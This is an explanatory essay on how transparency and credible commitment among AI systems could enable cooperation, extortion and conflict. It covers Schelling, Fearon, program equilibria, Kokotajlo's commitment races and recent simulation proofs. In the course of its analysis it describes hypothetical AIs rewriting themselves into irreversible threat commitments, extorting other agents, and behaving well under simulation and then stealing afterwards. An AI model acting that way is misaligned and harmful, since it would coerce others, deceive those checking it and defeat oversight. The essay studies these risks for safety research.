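# How transparency and credible commitment among AI systems can enable threats and conflict

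## How threats and promises became believable in game theory before 2019

AI systems may become able to inspect one another's code and to bind themselves to future actions more firmly than people or states usually can. These abilities would help them cooperate where distrust now gets in the way, but would also help one system extort another, because a threat only works if the target believes it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes both effects. Most of the theory behind it is older and has little to do with AI. It comes from the economics of bargaining, the study of war, and a short 2004 paper about computer programs that read each other before they act.

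An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds itself to a course of action and others have reason to believe it will follow through. A commitment device is whatever does the binding, such as a contract, an irreversible mechanism, or code that nobody can change. Agents have mutual transparency when they can inspect each other's code or inner workings, or can reliably predict each other's behaviour in some other way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and some can be bad for everyone.

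### Why a bare threat fails

A compellent threat is a threat to cause harm unless the target does what the threatener demands. Extortion is the main example. The simplest model is the threat game, in which one player may threaten, the other may give in or refuse, and carrying out the threat costs both. Clifton gives it these payoffs, with the target's number first:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
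| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players move in sequence. The threatener makes a demand, the target answers, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the punishment. Punishing at that point would lower the threatener's payoff by 2 without changing the target's answer. If dropping the matter leaves both sides at 0, a rational threatener drops it, and a target who foresees this refuses and loses nothing.

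Nash equilibrium alone does not deliver this result. If the threatener's strategy is to threaten and punish any refusal, and the target's is to give in, the two form a Nash equilibrium, since the target would rather lose 5 than 10 and the threatener is happy with 5. But the threatener would never want to carry out the punishment. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which rules out punishing a refusal here. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

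A visible, binding commitment to punish reverses the outcome. The target now loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it gives in. The threatener gains 5 and avoids the loss of 2 from punishing. It can do no more harm than before; it has only lost the option of backing down. Even an imperfect commitment can work. If the target puts the chance of punishment at *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so giving in is better once *p* exceeds one half. A committed threatener breaks even if targets give in to two of every seven threats, even though it must punish the other five refusals, and it gains on average if they give in more often.

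People also don't always behave as the theory predicts. Clifton points to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People commonly refuse unfair splits even though refusing costs them money, which has the same structure as carrying out a costly threat. Someone who expects to make many threats has a further reason to carry out each one, which is to protect their reputation. So unbacked threats sometimes work in practice. The argument from subgame perfection shows only that they have no force in a single encounter between players who are rational and know each other to be rational.

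The general point about commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.

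Promises, like threats, need a means of commitment to be believable. A kidnapper may want to release a victim, and the victim may want to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. Companies value the legal right to be sued because it lets them make promises that a lender can rely on. Schelling also saw that being unable to commit can protect people. His example of the secret ballot is an early case of less transparency making a threat useless. Nobody can check how a person voted, which makes it harder for him to sell his vote but also protects him from coercion.

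Schelling's essay also describes the main danger, which is that both parties may bind themselves to incompatible demands. It imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely, so whoever says them first wins the whole bargain. If the parties bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. If the two letters demand incompatible prices, there is no sale, although both parties wanted one. Schelling thought that awareness of this risk would deter some commitments. He also thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of binding themselves. They stake their reputations, hire agents with rigid instructions or stir up public opinion, but most of these methods are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

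### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

Commitment can serve extortion, but a lack of it can also lead to war. Wars are destructive, so for almost any war there is a settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational leaders may fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and has reason to exaggerate. The other is a commitment problem. Both sides may know what the settlement is, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later and has no way to rule that out.

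His simplest example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can commit to not doing so. Repeated encounters don't help, because the first betrayal may kill the victim, who then can't retaliate.

The case of a rising power is more common in history, and Fearon's model shows how it can lead to war. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two states dispute something worth 1 per period. Both discount the future by a tenth per period, so holding it forever is worth 10. State A has an even chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance from the next period on. War reduces each side's payoff by 2, and the winner keeps everything. Fighting now is therefore worth 3 to each side, while a permanent even split is worth 5 to each. But A would not keep to that split. From the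 next period on, war is worth only 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to state B, so B would accept any terms, and A, which sets the terms in this model, would take everything. The most A can offer in advance is the whole of the first period's benefit, worth 1, so B attacks now because war is worth 3.

A binding promise by A to keep to the even split would prevent this war, and so would a binding threat by B. Suppose B could commit itself to fight in any later period in which it got less than a third. A would then give B a third, because keeping two thirds for ever is worth 6.7 to A, while a war it has an 80% chance of winning is worth only 6. B's third is worth 3.3, more than it would get by attacking today. Fearon mentions this use of threats only in passing, but it deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it shows that credible threats can prevent wars as well as cause them.

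In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible stakes, such as a holy site or a throne, are commitment problems, though scholars had treated indivisibility as a separate cause of war. If each side's chance of winning a war is known, a lottery with the same odds gives each the same chance of getting the stake and spares both the cost of fighting. Both sides therefore prefer the lottery to war, but they lack a way to hold the loser to the result. Powell also showed more generally that if the amount one side can secure by force shifts from one period to the next by more than everything peace would save, some inefficient use of force follows even when both sides know all the facts.

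Commitment problems seem to explain some real wars, though the historical evidence is suggestive at best. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Long civil wars, which Powell discusses, may be better evidence. After a few years of fighting, each side knows the other's strength and resolve fairly accurately, so private information should no longer matter, yet the fighting continues.

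### Programs that read each other

In these cases, commitment would change the outcome, for good or ill, but the players have no reliable way to commit. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) described a setting in which they do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action. Submitting the program binds the player to it, and the other programs can read it to see what the player has committed to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces similar ideas back to the 1980s. Economists also arrived at nearly the same formalism. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that Kalai and colleagues used it to represent commitments between human institutions, such as firms that compete on price.

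The test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both do so, each player gets −1. If one player submits any other text, the opposing program defects and the player who deviated gets at most −2, so neither player gains by deviating. A pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of the program game in this way is called a program equilibrium. The players meet only once, with no outside enforcer and no reputation at stake, and neither has to trust the other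 by moving first, because each program's cooperation depends on the other program's text.

The same method works in many other games. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium, named after similar results for games that the same players repeat many times. Each player has a payoff floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this floor is −2. Tennenholtz showed that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of the players' strategies produces it and it leaves no player below their floor. The proof extends the copy-checking program. Everyone submits the same text, which assigns each player a strategy and a punishment that the others will impose if that player's text differs. Because the programs read each other's code, they can punish a deviation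 without the repeated play that the older theorems require.

Many outcomes satisfy the theorem besides cooperation at −1 each. Suppose a text assigns the second player to cooperate always and the first to cooperate 60% of the time, with defection as the penalty for any mismatch. The first player gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6, and the second gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8. This is a poor deal for the second player, but rejecting it would be worse, at −2. The first player gets most of the gain from cooperation, yet by the theorem's standard this arrangement is exactly as stable as the fair one.

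The results are worse in the threat game. The target's floor is −5 and the threatener's is 0, so programs can sustain no threats, full extortion, or any average payment in between. They can also sustain wasteful outcomes in which threats are carried out. For example, if the threatener threatens 60% of the time and the target gives in half the time, the threat is carried out in 30% of encounters. The target then averages −4.5 and the threatener 0.9. Both are above their floors, so if each faces the harshest response when its program deviates, neither gains by submitting a different one. Yet both would do better with a smaller payment and no punishment.

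An obvious objection to the fair program is that it is too brittle for anyone to rely on. If two people write it independently and their texts differ in one stray detail, the programs will defect against each other. Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria extremely fragile, but better designs existed by 2019. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the comparison of texts with simulation, which means running a copy of the other agent in advance to learn what it will do. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends when one cooperates outright, and each program further up the chain then copies that cooperation. With the payoffs above, always defecting against this program earns less than cooperating, as long as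 the small probability is below one half.

Better code of this kind removes accidental mismatches but does not settle which deal the programs should enforce. If one player submits the copy-checking program for the even deal and the other submits the one for the 60% deal, each program finds a mismatch, both defect, and both players get −2, much like the two bargainers whose letters crossed in the post. If one player can publish the 60% program first and make it final, the other's best reply is to submit the same text and accept −1.8.

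## The 2019–2020 argument that AI could strengthen both cooperation and threats

Because publishing a program first is an advantage, each player has a reason to hurry. In an August 2019 blog post, *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could end badly for everyone. He used the term "commitment race" for any case in which each agent gains by committing before the others do, and so commits too early. He described his argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". Clifton took up the idea in an agenda published the following January and asked how transparency would change such races.

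### Why agents would hurry to commit

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning that they choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their options came about. If someone has maliciously made it harmful for them to refuse a demand, they consider the harm but not the malice. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

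Concern for reputation usually restrains both bullying and giving in to bullies. For example, a consequentialist child may refuse to hand over lunch money because doing so would invite more demands. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or the effect on reputation is small enough. Two consequentialist agents should then each try to commit first, because the one that does can bully the other into giving in. A potential victim has the same reason to hurry, since it can escape a threat by committing to refuse before the threat is made.

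Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments, not on clock time. If one AI commits on Monday and another commits on Tuesday without knowing about it, the Monday commitment does not influence the Tuesday one. Knowing more about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage in bargaining, so an agent may prefer to commit before it learns more. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each one individually gains by not waiting.

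In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war, although both had meant the commitment as a defence.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a reasonable deal, and they can give very different results. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, the second can use at most 50, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives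 the first 66.7 and the second 33.3, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI insists on the solution that favours it, they demand 116.7 units in total, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

Such a mismatch is more likely in a race, but it can happen without one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that developers working independently could give their systems different bargaining rules, perhaps unintentionally. One system might then reject the other's offer over a territory, leading to war.

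Kokotajlo doubts that brutal threats and costly fights would be rare among AIs just because they are fairly rare among people today. An AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, whereas people can't give themselves lifelong resolve on a whim. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any person. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The family got through this safely because she had no way to bind herself to do it.

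### What the agenda expected machine intelligence to change

Clifton wrote about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected machine intelligence to change agents' abilities to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents. These abilities reinforce one another. An AI that can rewrite itself always has a way to bind itself to a commitment, and another AI that can model it accurately can tell whether the commitment is real.

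The hopeful part of the agenda is based on program games, in which programs that read each other can cooperate where ordinary players would not. Clifton thought this might give AIs an incentive to take part in such games. He also noted that legally enforceable contracts seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. But he did not think the theory of program games was ready for use. Most of it dealt with two players who meet once, and researchers still had to work out how to construct cooperative programs automatically for more general settings.

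Reading a system's code may not be enough to verify what it will do, either. In one example from the agenda, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons at the same moment. Each can read the other's program and see that it outputs "cooperate", but neither can verify that this output controls the finger on the button. Clifton calls this a credibility gap, and any real system that acts through hardware or other software could have one.

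He also asked whether AI might make credibility harder to establish in some ways. People evolved visible signs of anger that help make their intentions believable, and AIs have nothing equivalent. An agent's commitments are also only as credible as its workings are interpretable. If AI systems grow more opaque as they develop, an AI might want to commit while others can still check what it has done. That would add to the reasons to hurry in Kokotajlo's post.

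The same abilities could also strengthen threats. The law will enforce a promise to repay a loan, but it typically doesn't let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be imprisoned if he fails to carry it out. Human societies therefore help people commit to some things but not others. Clifton asked how much would change if anyone could commit to anything, and he worried that research in his own field, on credible commitment, might make compellent threats more common and more effective.

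*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a survey from December 2020, similarly warns that progress in cooperative abilities may improve coercive ones as a by-product. It adds that the two are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on coercion, for example when a group punishes members who break its rules. The survey also describes how smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically, can bind the parties without a central authority. This is useful where no trustworthy court exists, but it also means no court can refuse to enforce an extortionist's contract.

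### When transparency eases a race and when it worsens one

Clifton gave two examples in which transparency has opposite effects. A country that carefully monitors a rival is likely to detect work on a doomsday device, a machine that would commit the rival to a catastrophic response, so transparency makes it harder for both sides to commit dangerously at the same time. In the game of Chicken, each driver wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but he has less reason to do so if the other driver can't see it, so transparency encourages the dangerous act. Clifton left open which effect is stronger and suggested looking at historical cases such as the Treaty on Open Skies, under which member states allowed flights over their territory to monitor their military activities.

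In the agenda's version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if both yield. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, they crash and get −10 each. Without commitments, the game has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. If the other driver refuses to yield with probability *q*, yielding is worth −*q* on average and refusing is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. These are equal when *q* is 10%, so each driver refuses 10% of the time and they crash in 1% of games. The table compares this with three kinds of commitment.

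| | Driver A's average | Driver B's average | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
| A commits and B sees it at once | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| A commits and B never sees it | −0.1 | −1.9 | 10% |
| Both commit before either sees the other's commitment | −10 | −10 | 100% |

A commitment that B never sees gains A nothing, because B still refuses 10% of the time. It also hurts B and makes a crash ten times as likely. If B sees the commitment at once, it is worth 1 to A and causes no crash. So visibility makes committing attractive, and the disaster comes from the delay before the other side sees the commitment.

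Suppose A thinks there is a probability *r* that B will commit during that interval. If A commits, A gets −10 if B has also committed and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 11*r*. If A waits, A must yield if B has committed and otherwise plays the ordinary game, for an average of −0.1 − 0.9*r*. Committing is better as long as *r* is below about 11%. Faster verification leaves less time for a second commitment, which lowers the risk of a crash. But it also makes committing first safer, which gives each driver more reason to try it.

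Monitoring reveals the doomsday device while it is still being built, when the other side can object, bargain or threaten to respond. With the steering wheel, the other driver learns of the commitment only once it has been made. Transparency can therefore slow a race if it covers preparations, but if it covers only finished commitments, it mainly benefits whoever commits first. AIs that can bind themselves by changing a few lines of code may need very little preparation that others could observe.

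The result of the threat game also depends on who commits first and who can see the commitment. If the target refuses with probability *f*, a threat is worth 5 − 7*f* on average, so the threatener breaks even at five refusals in seven, as noted earlier. A target that visibly commits to refuse every time makes the threat worth −2. A threatener that sees this in time does better to make no threat, and both sides get 0. Even a commitment to refuse three times in four would be enough, because the threat would then be worth −0.25. But if the threatener commits to its threat before it sees that the target will always refuse, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

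In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a version of the race with AIs in a new research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they can check, for a total of 120%.

The natural fix is a conditional commitment, which depends on what the other party has done or committed to. Each AI could demand 60% but back down if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. The Center explains that this may fail because an AI that can see the other will back down can exploit this by making a high demand and keeping to it. Suppose that backing down means accepting 40%, and that two AIs that both back down split the resource evenly. An AI with the clause to back down then gets 50% against another that has it and 40% against one that doesn't.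 An AI without the clause gets 60% against one that has it and a conflict against one that doesn't, so choosing whether to include the clause is another game of Chicken.

An agent may also refuse to look at what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes agents that can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Alice, for example, may be planning a sophisticated program that she can't yet make credible. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. She can try to prevent this by visibly closing her channel until her program is ready. This is risky because Bob might do the same, and both would then commit without seeing the other's commitment, even though they could have inspected each other.

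### Whether advanced AIs would avoid the race

In his original post, Kokotajlo disputed the common first reaction that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would see the disaster coming. He argued that the pressure to commit early works against such foresight, because an AI may have to decide before it has thought the matter through. He added that even an AI wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

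Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the earliest writers on risks from AI, took the objection further. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose two players are splitting $10, both get nothing if they disagree, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player has committed to demanding $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done at least as well by asking for the fair share. For a demand of $9, the same rule gives a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

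The policy leaves both players with nothing in more than one in six encounters with a player who demands $6, and in more than four in nine with a player who demands $9. Yudkowsky accepts these losses because he expects the policy to discourage such demands.

Kokotajlo largely agreed about how a truly rational agent would behave. By his definition, Yudkowsky's player is not a consequentialist, because it sometimes turns down $4 when the only alternative left is nothing. But he worried about which agents people will build. The standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his narrow sense, and such reasoning works well in tasks that involve no other agents. An AI could learn it early in development and be caught in a race before it learned anything better. This is a reason for developers to train such systems carefully, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is. Kokotajlo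 expects AIs to handle these situations better than people do, though he considers the remaining risk too high to ignore.

DiGiovanni argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that Yudkowsky's policy can solve the whole problem, but only if nearly every capable agent adopts it and they all have the same idea of fairness. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or in which evidence they consider important. They may also face high-stakes bargaining well before they are capable enough for their methods to converge.

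The policy could also work if the other side adjusts to it, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that it will. Fearing exploitation, an agent that adopts the fair policy refuses to let its choice depend on the other's demand, and the other agent may reason the same way. In the threat game, suppose every threatener will threaten a target that is known to give in, and the target loses 5 each time. Suppose also that a fraction *g* of threateners have already bound themselves to threaten regardless, while the rest back down if the target commits to refusing. A target that commits to refusing then loses 10*g* on average, so it should do so only if it expects *g* to be below one half.

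Yudkowsky had also proposed a way to limit the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for both, and then offers a series of concessions, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each step is worse for both, so neither gains by holding out, but the two series should meet at something better than war. DiGiovanni imagines that a well-intentioned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy could use this procedure. Clippy declines because it is confident that Friendly will back down without it, and because it fears that Friendly will demand more once both know that the worst conflict is ruled out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had declined, which may be harder to verify than most commitments.

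*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) makes the most confident case against the problem. It considers an unusual setting in which artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe bargain by simulating each other. It argues that they are under no real time pressure, because an agent needs to commit before it simulates the other but can think for almost as long as it likes until then. Wise agents would use the time to settle on demands that are likely to be compatible. If their demands still clashed slightly, they would limit the damage by punishing in proportion.

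In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers more punishment, but the process converges, and both sides end up with 47%. Larger clashes end much worse. Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds would leave nothing. The scheme therefore works well if the agents can already guess each other's demands closely, but whether they can is the point in dispute.

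Within four days the author had become much less confident in the solution. In a first note, the author lowered the chance that it works to 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately and so come under its influence before committing. A second note described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. By the post's logic, this exception would help the agent in such encounters without encouraging more of them. But if agents adopt it, blind ultimatums succeed and the race returns. The author still thought the pie rule might keep small clashes from growing.

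DiGiovanni had already identified a problem with updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their bargaining position. Such agents can avoid careless commitments, because they can still take account of ideas they had overlooked. But if two of them ignore each other's demands, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. The more each expects the other to yield, the more reason it has to refuse, and nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible.

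DiGiovanni argues that, for the same reason, the fact that conflict harms everyone does not show that intelligent agents will avoid it. An agent can make the best choice given what it knows and still get a terrible result. With the payoffs above, if each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit during the interval, committing is worth 0.45 to each and waiting is worth −0.145. So both commit, and both get −10. He still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. But he warns against taking this for granted, since some AIs may have values very unlike ours and may think the gains from exploiting others are worth the risk of a fight.

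## Proofs and experiments since 2023 on when transparency and credible threats do harm

Most of that debate rests on thought experiments. Since 2023, researchers have also proved results about when both players gain if one can predict the other, and have put language models into games where they read each other's code or threaten each other. The proofs partly answer Clifton's question about transparency. We can learn less about extortion from the experiments, because the players had no way to bind themselves to a threat that would hurt them to carry out.

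### Paying to predict another player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to steal everything, in which case Alice would lose $100,000 and Bobble would gain $150,000. If Alice cannot simulate the AI, Bobble instructs it to steal with high probability in every equilibrium, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

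Suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to run the AI in a sandbox, at a cost of $7,000. She then trusts the AI only if the simulated copy cooperates. This doesn't make Bobble completely honest, because if the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble could then gain by stealing. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random:

- Blind trust costs Alice $100,000 whenever the AI defects, and simulation avoids that loss for $7,000. The two options are equally good for her if the AI defects 7% of the time.
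- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it gets $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. These are equal if she trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time.

Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000.

As simulation gets cheaper, Alice still simulates at a rate of 5/6, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, but Bobble defects less often. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750. Above $20,000, simulation is no longer worth it for her and the deal fails. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without checking, exists at all of these prices, so the ability to check makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

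Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their theorem applies when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action in advance. In such games, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every original one, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

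### When the ability to predict backfires

Simulation helps Bobble because it works like a commitment device. A player who expects the other side to predict its action and respond is in much the same position as one who moves first. This helps a player who needs to make a believable promise, but the predicting player can lose an advantage by simulating.

The paper's commitment game shows how. The reader (the player who can simulate) chooses a row, and the table lists the reader's payoff first.

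| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the other player whatever the reader does, so the reader chooses down and gets 2. But if the other player expects the reader to simulate, it does better by choosing right, because the reader's best response is then up. The other player gets 2 instead of 1, and the reader falls from 2 to 1.

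Being able to decline to simulate does not reliably protect the reader. If simulation is free, the original equilibrium survives, but small mistakes can upset it. If the reader gets even a small reward for simulating, the equilibrium disappears. The reader is then worse off for having an ability that nobody forces it to use, much as Kokotajlo's agents can lose by learning about each other's commitments.

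Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that pays each of them 100. One then protects the profits with a random four-letter password, and the other may try to guess it and steal the money. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail, so without simulation the second player doesn't try. If that player can easily predict the password by simulating the partner, stealing pays 200. The partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

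Chicken and the threat game have several equilibria, and simulation affects which one the players reach. If someone pays one player to simulate the other, that player always will, and the other can exploit this. In Clifton's version of Chicken, the result is the same as if the simulated driver had visibly committed first. The drivers no longer risk a crash, but the simulating driver has to give way and, not counting the subsidy, does worse than when both drivers choose at random.

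The outcome of the threat game depends on which side can read the other. A target that reads the threatener learns that the threat is real and gives in. If the threatener reads the target instead, the target can commit to refusing, and the threatener makes no threat. This suggests that potential victims should make themselves as readable as possible, the opposite of the lesson Schelling drew from the secret ballot.

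The difference arises because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the reader always makes its best response to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. Someone who coerces voters must be able to see how they voted and must have a believable intention to punish them. The model rules out the second condition, and so excludes any reader that has already committed to punishing refusal. The paper's results are therefore good evidence about trust and about threats by the simulated player, but not about extortion by a reader.

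There is also no simple general test for whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues proved that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is computationally hard in general. The problem becomes easy if the payoff penalty for simulating is small and the game's payoffs have no special ties or patterns. In some games, both players do best when there is some penalty, but not so much that simulation isn't worth using.

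### Randomness that the reader cannot predict

The trust result also assumes that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do. An AI with a private source of randomness might reveal only the probability of each action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues showed in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that this can undo the benefit.

Their trust game pays each side $20,000 if Alice trusts a robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and its owner, Bob, gains the same amount. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding. If Bob's robot always cooperated, he could lower the rate to 99% and Alice would still trust it after simulating. At 85%, her expected gain from trusting is exactly $2,000, which just covers the simulation. But she has already paid by the time she sees the result, so she would trust any robot that cooperates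 more than about 83.3% of the time. Bob can therefore lower the rate to that point, where her expected gain from trusting is zero. Alice foresees that she won't recover her $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium left is the one where she walks away.

The general theorem covers games in which the simulated player sees the reader's choice before acting. That player can respond as harshly as possible to every choice except the one it wants, and can make even that choice worth no more than the least the reader could secure alone. This strategy closely resembles extortion. It defeats itself because a reader who expects only that minimum has no reason to give up any payoff to simulate, so simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both. The theorem also excludes any response when another would leave both players better off, so it doesn't cover the punishment in the threat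 game, which harms both players.

Simulation of this kind can still help if Alice has a reasonable alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which pays each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. This gives him a reason to keep the rate at about 88%, where full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, more than the cost of checking. In equilibrium, Bob still occasionally uses a robot that always defects, but both players profit if simulation costs little enough.

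Kovařík and colleagues also proved that private randomness can even be an advantage where cooperation depends on privacy. In the business example, the reader could learn that its partner will choose a password at random without learning the password. The effect of transparency therefore depends on which facts an agent reveals as well as how many. A useful form of transparency would show whether an AI intends to keep its side of a deal without exposing anything the other side could steal.

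In both papers, one player can simulate the other with perfect accuracy, while the other cannot simulate at all. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a real agent might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The simulated agent also must not be able to tell the simulation from the real encounter, which they expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. An AI that recognises the simulation could cooperate there and steal afterwards.

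### How much transparency cooperation needs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) models what happens when both sides have partial information. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, rather than the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough, and its "caution" is the total it requires. Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removes.

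The researchers studied eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including one that always defects and one that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. They calculated the equilibria at each level of transparency and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about how programs behave and 0.07 for information about their source code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

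The sharp threshold is less certain than the overall trend because, for some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain mathematical proofs must be. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer to that problem, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no single threshold separates cooperation from defection.

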